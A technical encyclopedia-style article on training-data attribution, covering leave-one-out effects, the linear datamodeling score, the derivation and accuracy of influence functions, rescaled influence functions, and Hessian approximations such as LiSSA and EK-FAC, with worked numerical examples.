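# Training-Data Attribution: Tracing Model Behavior Back to Training Examples

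## What it means to attribute behavior to training data

Training-data attribution is the study of how a machine-learning model's behavior depends on individual training examples. When a chatbot gives a wrong date, or an image generator reproduces a living painter's style, attribution methods estimate which training examples contributed to that output and by how much. The best-known method, the influence function, comes from 1970s robust statistics. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in a 2017 paper, and Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, date the surge of newer methods from that paper. Researchers now use attribution to choose and clean training data, trace facts to documents, defend against planted data and value each contributor's data.

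### Basic terms

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called *parameters*, written together as $\theta$. Large language models have billions of them. Training sets these numbers using a collection of examples, the *training set* $D = \{z_1, \dots, z_n\}$. The examples are labeled photographs for an image classifier and passages of text for a language model. The *loss* $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on an example $z$. A language model's loss on a sentence is high when the model gives low probability to the words that actually come next. The *gradient* of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew. Training lowers the average loss by taking many small steps against the gradient, usually computed on a small batch of examples at a time.

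The *query* $q$ is the output or test example whose origin in the training data someone wants to find. Attribution first requires expressing the behavior as a single number, $f_q(\theta)$. This is usually the loss on the query, but it can also be a *logit*, the raw score that a model gives one possible answer before it converts scores into probabilities. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribution method as any function that takes a query and a training set of $n$ examples and returns $n$ numbers, one attribution score per example. Deng and colleagues also list methods that score single tokens (words or fragments of words) and methods that score entire domains of data.

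### The leave-one-out effect and its price

The most direct meaning of "this example mattered" comes from training twice, once on everything and once without the example, and comparing the results. The *leave-one-out effect* of $z_i$ on the query is

$$f_q(\theta_{D \setminus \{z_i\}}) - f_q(\theta_D),$$

where $\theta_D$ stands for the parameters that training on $D$ produces. If $f_q$ is the loss and the difference is positive, the model does worse on the query without $z_i$, so the example was helping.

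The same comparison works for a group $A$ of examples. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) takes the natural ground truth to be the change in test loss if the group had not been available for training. Groups matter because training data contains repetition. If forty web pages carry the same sentence, deleting one may change almost nothing, while deleting all forty may remove the behavior.

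There is a further complication. Two training runs on identical data end with different parameters, because the starting values and the order of the examples are random. A single pair of runs therefore mixes the effect of the data with luck. The usual remedy is to average over random seeds $\xi$, the numbers that fix those random choices. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write the expected output after training on a subset $S$ as

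$$F_q(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,[\,f_q(S,\xi)\,],$$

and the effect of removing $A$ becomes $F_q(D \setminus A) - F_q(D)$.

Nobody can measure the effect of every training example by retraining at scale. Brute force takes $n$ retrainings, one per training point (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*). Suppose a small classifier trains in one minute on 50,000 images. Leaving out each image in turn takes about 35 days of computing, or nearly six months with five seeds per image. For a language model, one run can take weeks and the training set can hold billions of documents. Measuring the effect of every group is even harder, since just 100 examples have more than $10^{30}$ subsets. Researchers can train on a sample of subsets and fit scores to the results, but Park and colleagues estimate that accurate scores may require tens or even hundreds of thousands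 of trained models. Most methods in this field estimate what retraining would show, using far less retraining or none.

### Changing, resembling, stating

Someone who asks where a model's answer came from may be asking which training examples changed the model's behavior, which ones resemble the output, or which ones state its content.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "What is the diameter of the moon?" with "3,475 kilometers". In the paper's terms, an encyclopedia entry that states this figure is a *corroborative* source, whichever model gave the answer and whether or not the entry was in any training set. A *contributive* source must come from the training data, and a model trained without it would behave differently. Resemblance is a looser relation than either.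 A text search that ranks documents by shared words could place a page about the diameter of Mars near the top, even though the page doesn't support the answer.

The three can differ in practice. For models trained on Wikipedia, *Under the Influence* (2026) examined the ten sentences with the highest influence scores for facts such as Paris being the capital of France. Of these sentences, 66% mentioned only one of the relevant entities, such as Paris alone, and only 19% mentioned both. The rankings come from an approximate influence function rather than retraining, so estimation error may explain part of this result. But the definition of influence does not require an influential sentence to contain the fact. Similarly, Park and colleagues warn that visual similarity does not fully capture the influence of one image on another.

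Which relation matters depends on the use. A lawyer checking a generated brief needs documents that state the law correctly, even if they weren't in the training data. A citation is little help to an engineer who wants the model to stop repeating a falsehood, because she needs to find the training examples that caused the model to repeat it.

Even the causal question is imprecise until we define what counts as a change in the output. Worledge and colleagues imagine removing one source from the training data, retraining the model, and asking it again for the moon's diameter. If it replies "3,475,000 meters", the meaning is unchanged, although the loss on the original string may have changed considerably. If it replies "At least 3,000 kilometers", the claim is weaker. A score based on loss can miss this distinction, which a score based on meaning is designed to capture.

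### Three choices behind an influence score

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, turn this looseness into a framework. An influence score, they argue, has a definite meaning only after three choices:

- the behavior $B$, meaning the number that stands for what the model did (a loss, a logit, a margin between two answers);
- the intervention $\mathcal{P}$ on the data, such as deleting the example or giving it more weight in the loss;
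- the counterfactual training process $\mathcal{T}$, which turns the altered data into an altered model, for instance by full retraining or by a single gradient step from the finished model.

The influence of example $k$ on query $q$ is then the expected difference

$$I(q,k) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,B(q;\theta_k^{\text{cf}}) - B(q;\theta_D)\,],$$

with $\theta_k^{\text{cf}}$ the parameters that $\mathcal{T}$ produces under the intervention on example $k$. Two methods can disagree because one of them approximates its target badly. They can also disagree because they have different targets, and in that case both may be right.

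To measure how large the second kind of disagreement gets, Li and colleagues used logistic regression, a linear classifier simple enough to give exact answers. They trained it on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. With a mild penalty on large parameters, the training loss has a single lowest point, which a computer can find almost exactly. Each run had 20,000 training examples, 1,000 queries and 1,000 candidate examples to rank for each query. They changed one choice at a time and compared the rankings by Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

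| Choice that changed | Rankings compared | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Query loss and soft margin | 1.000 |
| Behavior | Query loss and hard margin | 0.747 |
| Behavior | Query loss and query logit | 0.408 |
| Intervention | Leave-one-out and very slight upweighting | 0.980 |
| Intervention | Leave-one-out and strong upweighting | 0.771 |
| Training process | One gradient step and five steps | 0.957 |
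| Training process | One gradient step and inverse-Hessian response | 0.043 |

The soft margin gives the same order as the loss because one is a strictly increasing function of the other. The logit can give a different order because an example may raise the right answer's score but raise the wrong answers' scores even more, which improves the logit and worsens the loss.

The two rankings in the last row, one from a single gradient step and the other from the inverse-Hessian response, agree on only about 52% of pairs ($\tau = 0.043$), barely more than chance. They agree more at the top, where the lists of the highest-ranked 5% overlap by 38%. A single gradient step moves the parameters along one example's gradient. The inverse-Hessian response, which is the basis of influence functions, describes where the parameters would settle if that example were weighted slightly more and training then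 ran to its new optimum, with all the other examples still contributing to the loss. (The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes its curvature.) The parameters then move little in directions that the rest of the data constrains tightly and a lot in directions it constrains loosely.

A linear classifier is very different from a language model. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on a small convolutional network, which has no single best solution, and the behavior and process results held up (0.501 for loss against logit, 0.058 for one step against the inverse Hessian). Agreement between deletion and upweighting fell to around zero, but that figure is harder to interpret because re-optimizing such a network is inexact.

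The choice of behavior also affected how well attribution found corrupted training examples for Qwen3-8B, an open language model. The team fine-tuned it on 5,000 science questions, of which 500 had been given wrong answers and another 500 had been given explanations from other questions. They measured how well attribution found each corrupted group by the area under the precision–recall curve, where random guessing scores roughly 0.1. Wrong answers were easy to find when the behavior was the answer's logit or margin (0.64 to 0.94, depending on the method), but scores were close to random when it was the loss on the explanation (0.11 to 0.13). For the mismatched explanations, the loss on the explanation worked better than the answer's logit or margin.

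A mismatch of targets can therefore scramble a ranking even without approximation error. Li and colleagues suspect that this mismatch explains most of the disagreement among published methods on deep networks. Their exact experiment cannot settle whether it does, because it relies on an exact reference, which deep networks lack.

### The linear datamodeling score

Comparing methods calls for a common test, and the standard one is the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023. It measures how well a method's scores predict the results of actual retraining. The tester draws $M$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training set, all of the same size, and retrains the model on each, preferably with several seeds whose outputs are then averaged. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its scores $\tau_i(q)$ for the examples in it:

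$$G_q(S) = \sum_{i:\, z_i \in S} \tau_i(q).$$

The LDS for the query is the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions $G_q(S_j)$ and the actual outputs $F_q(S_j)$. The method's overall score is the average LDS over many queries.

In a toy case, a method gives four training examples, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the scores 3, 1, 0 and −1, and we consider four subsets of two examples each.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Output after retraining | Actual rank |
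|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c, d$ | −1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| $b, d$ | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 3 |
| $a, d$ | 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 2 |
| $a, b$ | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the squares of these differences add up to 2. Spearman's formula then gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4\,(4^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{12}{60} = 0.8.$$

Only the order of the predictions matters, so a method is not penalized if its scores are all ten times too large. However, summing individual scores loses information about how examples act jointly, because each example gets only one number. In one test in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026), a nonlinear predictor of retraining results reached a correlation of 0.738 when it predicted whole subsets directly, but only 0.386 when its predictions were converted to individual scores and then summed.

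In Li and colleagues' terms, the LDS also has its own specification, which is to remove many examples at random and retrain in full. A method that accurately describes a single gradient step may score poorly on the LDS simply because the method estimates something different.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) also takes a lot of computation. Testing $M$ subsets with $R$ seeds each requires $M \times R$ retrainings. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets, with as many seeds as its computing budget allowed. Vary and colleagues note that the computation required limits the LDS to small models, where using too few subsets or seeds also introduces statistical error.

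### The main families of methods

Cherian, in *Data Attribution*, sorts attribution methods by purpose into corroborative, game-theoretic (dividing credit fairly) and predictive, while Deng and colleagues sort them by how they measure influence. The table draws on both classifications and includes text search alongside the causal methods because people often use it for the same job.

| Family | The question behind it |
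|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | How would the output change if the model trained again without this example? |
| Influence functions | How would the output shift if this example counted slightly more and the model settled at its new optimum? |
| Gradient similarity | Would a training step on this example raise or lower the loss on the query? |
| Unrolling | How would a change to this example have carried through the later steps of this training run? |
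| Datamodels and TRAK | What would the output be if the model trained on this subset of the data? |
| Shapley values | What share of the credit for the model's performance should this example get? |
| Text search | Which documents share the output's words? |

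## Influence functions: how one example moves a trained model

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from a single trained model. Deleting an example reduces its weight in the training loss to zero. To estimate the effect, we calculate how fast the parameters change when the weight is reduced by a tiny amount, then assume they keep changing at that rate until the weight reaches zero.

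### Origins in statistics

In *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum, Jaeckel (1972) modified the jackknife, which omits each observation in turn and recomputes an estimate to measure the estimate's variability. Jaeckel slightly reduced the observation's weight instead of omitting it, and took the limit as the reduction approached zero. For the variance of a sample, the derivative with respect to the weight of observation $X_k$ is $(X_k - \bar X)^2$ minus the variance. Giving an observation more weight therefore raises the variance if it lies more than one standard deviation from the mean, and lowers the variance if it lies closer.

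Jaeckel credits Frank Hampel with defining the same derivative in 1968 and naming it the "influence curve". Let $T$ be an estimator, meaning a rule that turns a distribution $F$ of data into a number. Its influence curve at the point $x$ is

$$\mathrm{IC}(x) = \lim_{t \to 0} \frac{T((1-t)F + t\,\delta_x) - T(F)}{t},$$

where $\delta_x$ puts all its probability on $x$. For the mean, this is $x$ minus the mean, which grows without limit, so one wild observation can drag the mean anywhere. The median has a bounded curve. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, used such derivatives to study how well estimators withstand small changes in the data.

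Regression analysts wanted to know which points in a particular dataset determined the fit. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) introduced a measure of each point's contribution to a least-squares estimate. In *Residuals and Influence in Regression*, Cook and Weisberg (1982) then tried to base such measures on the influence curve. Cook (1986) later doubted that this helped, because the curve depends on the true distribution behind the data. The machine-learning version of the influence curve avoids this problem by differentiating the fit to the actual training set.

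### Deriving the formula

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, set out the derivation for any model that minimizes an average loss. Let

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i;\theta)$$

have its minimum at $\hat\theta$. Now give one example, $z_k$, a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and let the model settle at its new minimum:

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \,\{\, J(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z_k;\theta) \,\}.$$

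Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives the original model, and setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes the example from the sum, which is the same as deleting it from the training set.

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every small $\epsilon$

$$\nabla J(\hat\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell(z_k;\hat\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Since the left side stays at zero as $\epsilon$ varies, its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero too:

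$$\left[\nabla^2 J(\hat\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla^2 \ell(z_k;\hat\theta(\epsilon))\right]\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla \ell(z_k;\hat\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Setting $\epsilon = 0$ removes the second term in the brackets. With $H = \nabla^2 J(\hat\theta)$ for the Hessian, we get

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z_k;\hat\theta).$$

Jaeckel's memorandum already contains the one-parameter case, in which the inverse Hessian is just division by an average slope. The chain rule then carries the parameter change over to the query:

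$$\mathcal{I}(q,k) = \frac{d f_q(\hat\theta(\epsilon))}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla f_q(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z_k;\hat\theta).$$

Multiplying by $-1/n$ turns this rate into an estimate of the leave-one-out effect:

$$f_q(\theta_{D\setminus\{z_k\}}) - f_q(\theta_D) \approx -\tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathcal{I}(q,k).$$

With this sign convention, a positive $\mathcal{I}(q,k)$ means extra weight on the example raises $f_q$. If $f_q$ is the loss on the query, a positive score marks a harmful example and a negative score a helpful one. Some papers use the opposite sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), for instance, a positive score means removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

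Logistic regression makes the parts of the formula visible. With labels $y = \pm 1$ and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, the influence on the query's loss is

$$-\,y_q\, y_k\;\sigma(-y_q\theta^\top x_q)\;\sigma(-y_k\theta^\top x_k)\;x_q^\top H^{-1} x_k.$$

The factor $\sigma(-y_k\theta^\top x_k)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label for the training example. An example that the model classifies correctly with near certainty therefore has almost no influence, however closely it resembles the query. The inverse Hessian accounts for how much a change in the parameters would raise the loss on the other training examples.

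Koh and Liang left out these factors one at a time in a classifier that separated handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help the model classify a test 7, and every training 1 appeared to hurt. This happens because pixel values are never negative, so the inner product of two images is never negative. The full formula identified many training 7s that made the test 7 harder to classify.

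### What the derivation assumes

The loss must be twice differentiable and have a single minimum. If there are several minima, retraining without $z_k$ could end in a different one, and a derivative at the old minimum cannot account for that change.

Training must also have reached the minimum, because the derivation starts from a gradient of zero. If training stops early, the gradient is not zero, and more training would move the parameters even if the data stayed the same.

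The Hessian must be invertible. If the loss is flat in some direction, the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue and no inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive constant $\lambda$ to the Hessian's diagonal and has the same effect as penalizing large parameters. Zhu and Cangelosi also describe replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative eigenvalues. Deep networks routinely fail to meet these conditions, and their Hessians are far too large to invert directly.

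Finally, the change in weight must be small enough for the initial rate to predict the effect well. As Li and colleagues increased the extra weight in their clothing-picture classifier, the formula's ranking moved further from the ranking after full re-optimization. Deleting an example always changes its weight by $1/n$, but whether that is small enough depends on the example.

### A regression with three points

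Take the model $y = wx$, which has one parameter, and the data points $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,4)$. With the loss $\tfrac12(y - wx)^2$, the best slope is

$$w = \frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2} = \frac{17}{14} \approx 1.214.$$

The first two points lie exactly on a line of slope 1, and the third pulls the slope up.

To estimate what happens without the third point, we need its gradient and the Hessian. The *residual*, the gap between the observed and fitted value, is $4 - 3 \times 1.214 = 0.357$, so the gradient is $-3 \times 0.357 = -1.071$. The Hessian of the average loss is $14/3$. The estimated change in $w$ is therefore

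$$\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla\ell = \frac13 \times \frac{3}{14} \times (-1.071) = -0.077,$$

which gives a slope of 1.138. Refitting to the first two points gives exactly 1.000. The estimate has the right direction but covers only about a third of the distance.

| Point removed | Exact slope | Influence estimate | Share of the true change captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.231 | 1.230 | 93% |
| (2, 2) | 1.300 | 1.276 | 71% |
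| (3, 4) | 1.000 | 1.138 | 36% |

To see where the error comes from, we can remove the third point gradually. If it keeps a fraction $1 - t$ of its weight, the slope and its rate of change are

$$w(t) = \frac{17 - 12t}{14 - 9t}, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{-15}{(14 - 9t)^2}.$$

As the third point loses weight, the slope changes at a rate of −0.077 at the start and −0.6 at the end, nearly eight times as fast. This point supplies 9 of the 14 units of curvature, and the slope changes faster as that curvature is removed. The influence estimate, however, uses the starting rate throughout. The first point supplies only 1 unit, so its rate rises slightly, from 0.0153 to 0.0178.

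The share of the curvature that a point supplies is its *leverage*. Here it is $h_k = x_k^2 / \sum x_i^2$, or $1/14$, $4/14$ and $9/14$ for the three points. Dividing the estimated change by $1 - h_k$ corrects the error. For the third point,

$$\frac{-0.0765}{1 - 9/14} = -0.214,$$

and $1.214 - 0.214 = 1.000$, the exact answer. The correction works because $14 \times (1 - 9/14) = 5$, which is the curvature that the other two points supply.

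The chain rule adds a separate error if the query's output is a nonlinear function of the parameters. For the query $(4,4)$ with the same squared loss, removing the third point lowers the query's loss by 0.367. Even with the exact change in $w$, the chain rule predicts a fall of 0.735, twice the true amount, because the loss flattens as $w$ approaches 1. This error doesn't occur for the prediction $4w$, which is linear in $w$.

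### Rescaled influence functions

In ordinary least squares with several inputs, leverage becomes $h_k = x_k^\top (\sum_i x_i x_i^\top)^{-1} x_k$, and dividing the influence estimate by $1 - h_k$ still gives the exact parameters. The leverages add up to the number of parameters. With 1,000 examples and 10 parameters, the average leverage is 0.01, so the correction hardly matters. With 500 parameters, the average leverage is 0.5, so an influence estimate for a typical example captures about half of the true change.

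Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, built this correction into a general method. For each example, they take one *Newton step* on the loss that remains without it: they approximate that loss by a quadratic and jump to the quadratic's minimum. The step uses the Hessian of the remaining data, whereas the ordinary formula uses the Hessian of all the data. In logistic regression, this again amounts to dividing by $1 - h_k$, with

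$$h_k = p_k(1 - p_k)\,x_k^\top H_{\text{sum}}^{-1} x_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability and $H_{\text{sum}}$ the Hessian of the summed loss. The result is no longer exact, because the curvature of the logistic loss changes with the parameters. Daryl Pregibon had noticed in 1981 that single Newton steps are remarkably accurate for leave-one-out estimates in logistic regression. The new part is to add the corrected effects of single examples to predict the removal of a group, which avoids inverting a new Hessian for each group.

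In the three-point regression, removing the first and second points together gives a slope of 1.333. Adding the ordinary estimates gives 1.291, and adding the corrected ones gives 1.316. Some error remains because each correction ignores the curvature lost by removing the other point.

Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the two methods with retraining on five classification tasks involving images, email and sound recordings. For each task, they used logistic regression on fixed features and removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. The rescaled estimates were consistently more accurate, while the ordinary ones were usually too small. The two methods gave similar estimates when there were many more examples than features, or when a strong penalty kept the parameters small.

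These results help explain why influence functions often rank examples well while understating their effects. If all examples have similar leverage, the correction multiplies every score by nearly the same number and leaves their order unchanged. But in the cat-versus-dog task, ordinary influence functions ranked groups of examples incorrectly, while the rescaled ones remained accurate.

Rubinstein and Hopkins also make a theoretical case for the rescaled method, though their comparison is informal and covers linear regression on Gaussian data. With $n$ examples and $d$ parameters, their bound keeps the relative error small when the number of removed examples is well below $n/\sqrt{d}$. An earlier guarantee for the ordinary method, from *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2019), applies only up to about $n/d^2$. That paper revived Jaeckel's idea as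 a substitute for repeated refitting in cross-validation. For 10,000 examples and 100 parameters, the limits are roughly 1,000 removed examples for the rescaled method and one for the ordinary method, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Ordinary influence functions may do better than this guarantee in practice. The experiments on the rescaled method cover only logistic regression, and it still needs an inverse Hessian.

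### How closely early estimates matched retraining

Before 2017, influence diagnostics were mostly used on small datasets; one of Cook and Weisberg's examples had 24 observations and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang applied the formula to image classifiers of the time. Their first test used a logistic regression model with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 handwritten digits. They chose a test digit that the model misclassified, computed the influence of every training image on its loss, and took the 500 images with the largest scores. They then removed each of these images separately and retrained the model each time. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

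A harder test used a small convolutional network that broke the method's assumptions. The network had 2,616 parameters and had not converged after 500,000 training steps. Its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so the influence calculation added damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential images, predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86. However, each retraining run started from the finished network and lasted 30,000 steps, so the test measured the response near an existing solution and left out the variation from retraining from scratch. Like the LDS, a correlation does not measure whether the estimates have the right scale.

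They also tried a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner where the second derivative does not exist. The plain formula greatly overestimated the effects. When they computed influence with a smoothed version of the loss, the correlation with actual retraining rose to 0.95.

Koh and Liang used influence estimates to trace a model's errors to a fault they had introduced into its training data. The model predicted which diabetic patients would return to hospital, and its dataset covered about 20,000 patients, including 24 young children. They removed 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its learned coefficients did not make the cause obvious, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the indicator for being a child. But when they estimated influence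 for one misclassified child, the four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients on the list.

Koh and Liang also used influence to attack a model. They differentiated the formula with respect to a training image's pixels, which showed how to alter the image to raise the loss on a chosen test image. They tried this on a dog-versus-fish classifier with 1,800 training images, in which only the top layer was trainable. The model had classified 591 test images correctly, and they attacked each one separately. Altering one training image, too slightly for a person to see, reversed the prediction for 335 of them. Altering ten training images per test image reversed the prediction for all but one.

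### Self-influence

The query can also be a training example. *Self-influence* is the estimated effect of an example on the model's loss on that same example:

$$\mathcal{I}(k,k) = -\nabla\ell(z_k;\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_k;\hat\theta).$$

When the Hessian is positive definite, the influence of $z_k$ on its own loss is never positive, because giving an example more weight cannot worsen the model's fit to it. Researchers therefore often drop the minus sign and report the absolute value. Dividing that value by $n$ estimates how much the loss on $z_k$ would rise if the model had never trained on it.

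In the three-point regression, these estimated rises are 0.003, 0.052 and 0.082 for the first, second and third points. Refitting gives 0.004, 0.088 and 0.436. The estimates are in the right order, but the one for the third point, which has the highest leverage, is again the worst, at less than a fifth of the refitted value. An example has high self-influence when a model trained on the rest of the data predicts it badly, as happens when its label is wrong, so Koh and Liang proposed checking such examples first when looking for label errors.

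## Computing influence in large networks

The influence formula contains the inverse Hessian, but for a large network even the Hessian is too big to store. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has $4{,}096^2$, or 16.8 million, weights. The layer's block of the Hessian has a row and a column for each weight, so it has about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries. At four bytes each, they would fill 1.1 petabytes, and inverting the block would take on the order of $5 \times 10^{21}$ operations. A large language model can have hundreds of such layers.

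The formula doesn't need the whole inverse, however. It needs only the inverse multiplied by a gradient. Because the Hessian is symmetric, we can attach the inverse to the query's gradient and look for the vector $x$ that solves

$$(H + \lambda I)\,x = \nabla f_q,$$

where $\lambda$ is the damping. The influence of example $k$ is then $-x^\top \nabla\ell(z_k)$. This takes one solve per query, whereas attaching the inverse to the training gradients would take one per training example.

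### Hessian-vector products

Multiplying the Hessian by a vector $v$ is much cheaper than forming the Hessian. The product measures how the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$:

$$Hv = \frac{d}{dr}\,\nabla J(\theta + r v)\bigg|_{r=0}.$$

Barak Pearlmutter showed in 1994 how to compute this derivative, $Hv$, exactly. Current software computes the gradient, takes its inner product with $v$, and differentiates the result with respect to the parameters. Time and memory grow in proportion to the number of parameters, not its square. Several solvers use these Hessian-vector products to find $x$ without storing $H$.

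### Three solvers

*Conjugate gradient* solves the equation by minimizing $\tfrac12 x^\top (H+\lambda I)x - x^\top \nabla f_q$ over $x$. Each step uses one Hessian-vector product to choose a new search direction that doesn't undo earlier progress. With exact arithmetic, it finishes in at most as many steps as there are parameters, and it often gets close much sooner. It works best when every step uses the same matrix, which requires a pass over all the data at each step. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) points out that it tends to perform poorly when the products come from small random batches.

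*LiSSA*, which Koh and Liang used, tolerates random batches. It rests on the geometric series $1/a = 1 + (1-a) + (1-a)^2 + \cdots$, which holds for a matrix too if its eigenvalues are small enough. Starting from zero, the solver repeats

$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \alpha\,(H_j + \lambda I)\,x_j + \alpha\,\nabla f_q,$$

where $H_j$ is the Hessian on a fresh batch and $\alpha$ is a step size below $1/(\sigma_{\max} + \lambda)$, with $\sigma_{\max}$ the largest eigenvalue. LiSSA can average several runs to reduce the noise from the batches.

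This recursion converges slowly in flat directions. Without damping, the part of $x$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\sigma$ reaches a fraction $1 - (1-\alpha\sigma)^J$ of its final value after $J$ steps. With $\alpha = 0.9$, ten steps are plenty for $\sigma = 1$, but for $\sigma = 0.001$ they cover only 0.9% of the distance, and 1,000 steps cover only 59%. Neural networks have eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude, so LiSSA can need thousands of steps per query. Stopping early has roughly the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping.

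*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa et al., 2022) applied *Arnoldi iteration* to attribution. This method does most of the computation before any query. It repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian and makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. The resulting small set of vectors captures the Hessian's most extreme eigenvalues. The method keeps the leading eigenvectors, expresses every gradient in terms of them, and divides each component by its eigenvalue. Each later query takes little compute, but the method discards all other directions, including most of the flat ones.

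### The Gauss–Newton approximation

Negative curvature breaks both conjugate gradient and LiSSA. If $H + \lambda I$ has a negative eigenvalue, the quadratic has no lowest point, and the LiSSA recursion grows without limit along that eigenvector. The usual solution is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix. Write $u_i$ for the network's outputs on example $i$, $J_i$ for their derivatives with respect to the parameters, and $H_i^{(u)}$ for the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The Hessian then splits into two parts:

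$$H = \underbrace{\frac1n \sum_i J_i^\top H_i^{(u)} J_i}_{G} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac1n \sum_i \sum_c \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial u_{i,c}}\,\nabla^2_\theta u_{i,c}}_{R}.$$

The Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ keeps the curvature of the loss but approximates the network's outputs as linear in the parameters. The usual losses are convex in the outputs, so $v^\top G v$ is an average of non-negative terms and $G$ has no negative eigenvalues. The residual $R$ contains the curvature of the network itself. It shrinks as the model fits its training examples, because the factors $\partial \ell_i / \partial u_{i,c}$ go to zero.

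A network with two weights shows the difference. Let its output be $w_1 w_2$, its target 1, and its loss $\tfrac12(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$. At $w_1 = w_2 = 0.5$,

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}, \quad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Hessian has eigenvalues 0.75 and −0.25, and $G$ has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0. $G$ has no negative eigenvalue, but it still needs damping because one eigenvalue is zero.

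### K-FAC and EK-FAC

The Gauss–Newton matrix is as large as the Hessian. *Kronecker-factored approximate curvature* (K-FAC), which James Martens and Roger Grosse developed in 2015 to speed up training, compresses it by using the structure of a layer. Suppose a layer turns its inputs $a$ into outputs $s = Wa$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $s$. The gradient for the weights is then $g a^\top$, so 4,096 + 4,096 numbers determine all 16.8 million entries. The layer's block of $G$ is the average of $aa^\top \otimes gg^\top$, where the Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. K-FAC replaces this average of products with a product of averages:

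$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \quad S = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top].$$

*EK-FAC*, from a 2018 paper by Thomas George and colleagues, corrects the eigenvalues. The full calculation for the example layer, ignoring biases, is as follows.

1. Run training examples through the network and accumulate $A$ and $S$. To compute $g$, draw labels from the model's own predicted probabilities, because the real labels would give a different matrix. Each factor is 4,096 × 4,096, and together they take 134 megabytes instead of 1.1 petabytes.
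2. Find the eigenvectors $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ of the two factors. The work grows with $4{,}096^3$, about $7 \times 10^{10}$.
3. Run through the data again, rotate each gradient to $Q_S^\top (g a^\top) Q_A$, and average the square of every entry. This gives a 4,096 × 4,096 table $\Lambda$ with one curvature value for each of the 16.8 million directions. K-FAC skips this step and multiplies the eigenvalues of $A$ and $S$ instead.
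4. Arrange the query's gradient for this layer as a matrix $V$. Compute $Q_S^\top V Q_A$, divide each entry by the matching entry of $\Lambda$ plus $\lambda$, and rotate back. Call the result $X$; it is this layer's part of the solution $x$.
5. For each training example, multiply $X$ by the example's gradient entry by entry and add up the products. Sum over layers and reverse the sign.

The first three steps happen once per model and the fourth once per query. The fifth needs a forward and a backward pass for every candidate example. For a language model that saw its corpus once, scoring the entire corpus therefore takes about as much computation as training the model again, although many queries can be scored in the same run through the corpus. Researchers can reduce this computation by first narrowing the candidates with a word-matching filter.

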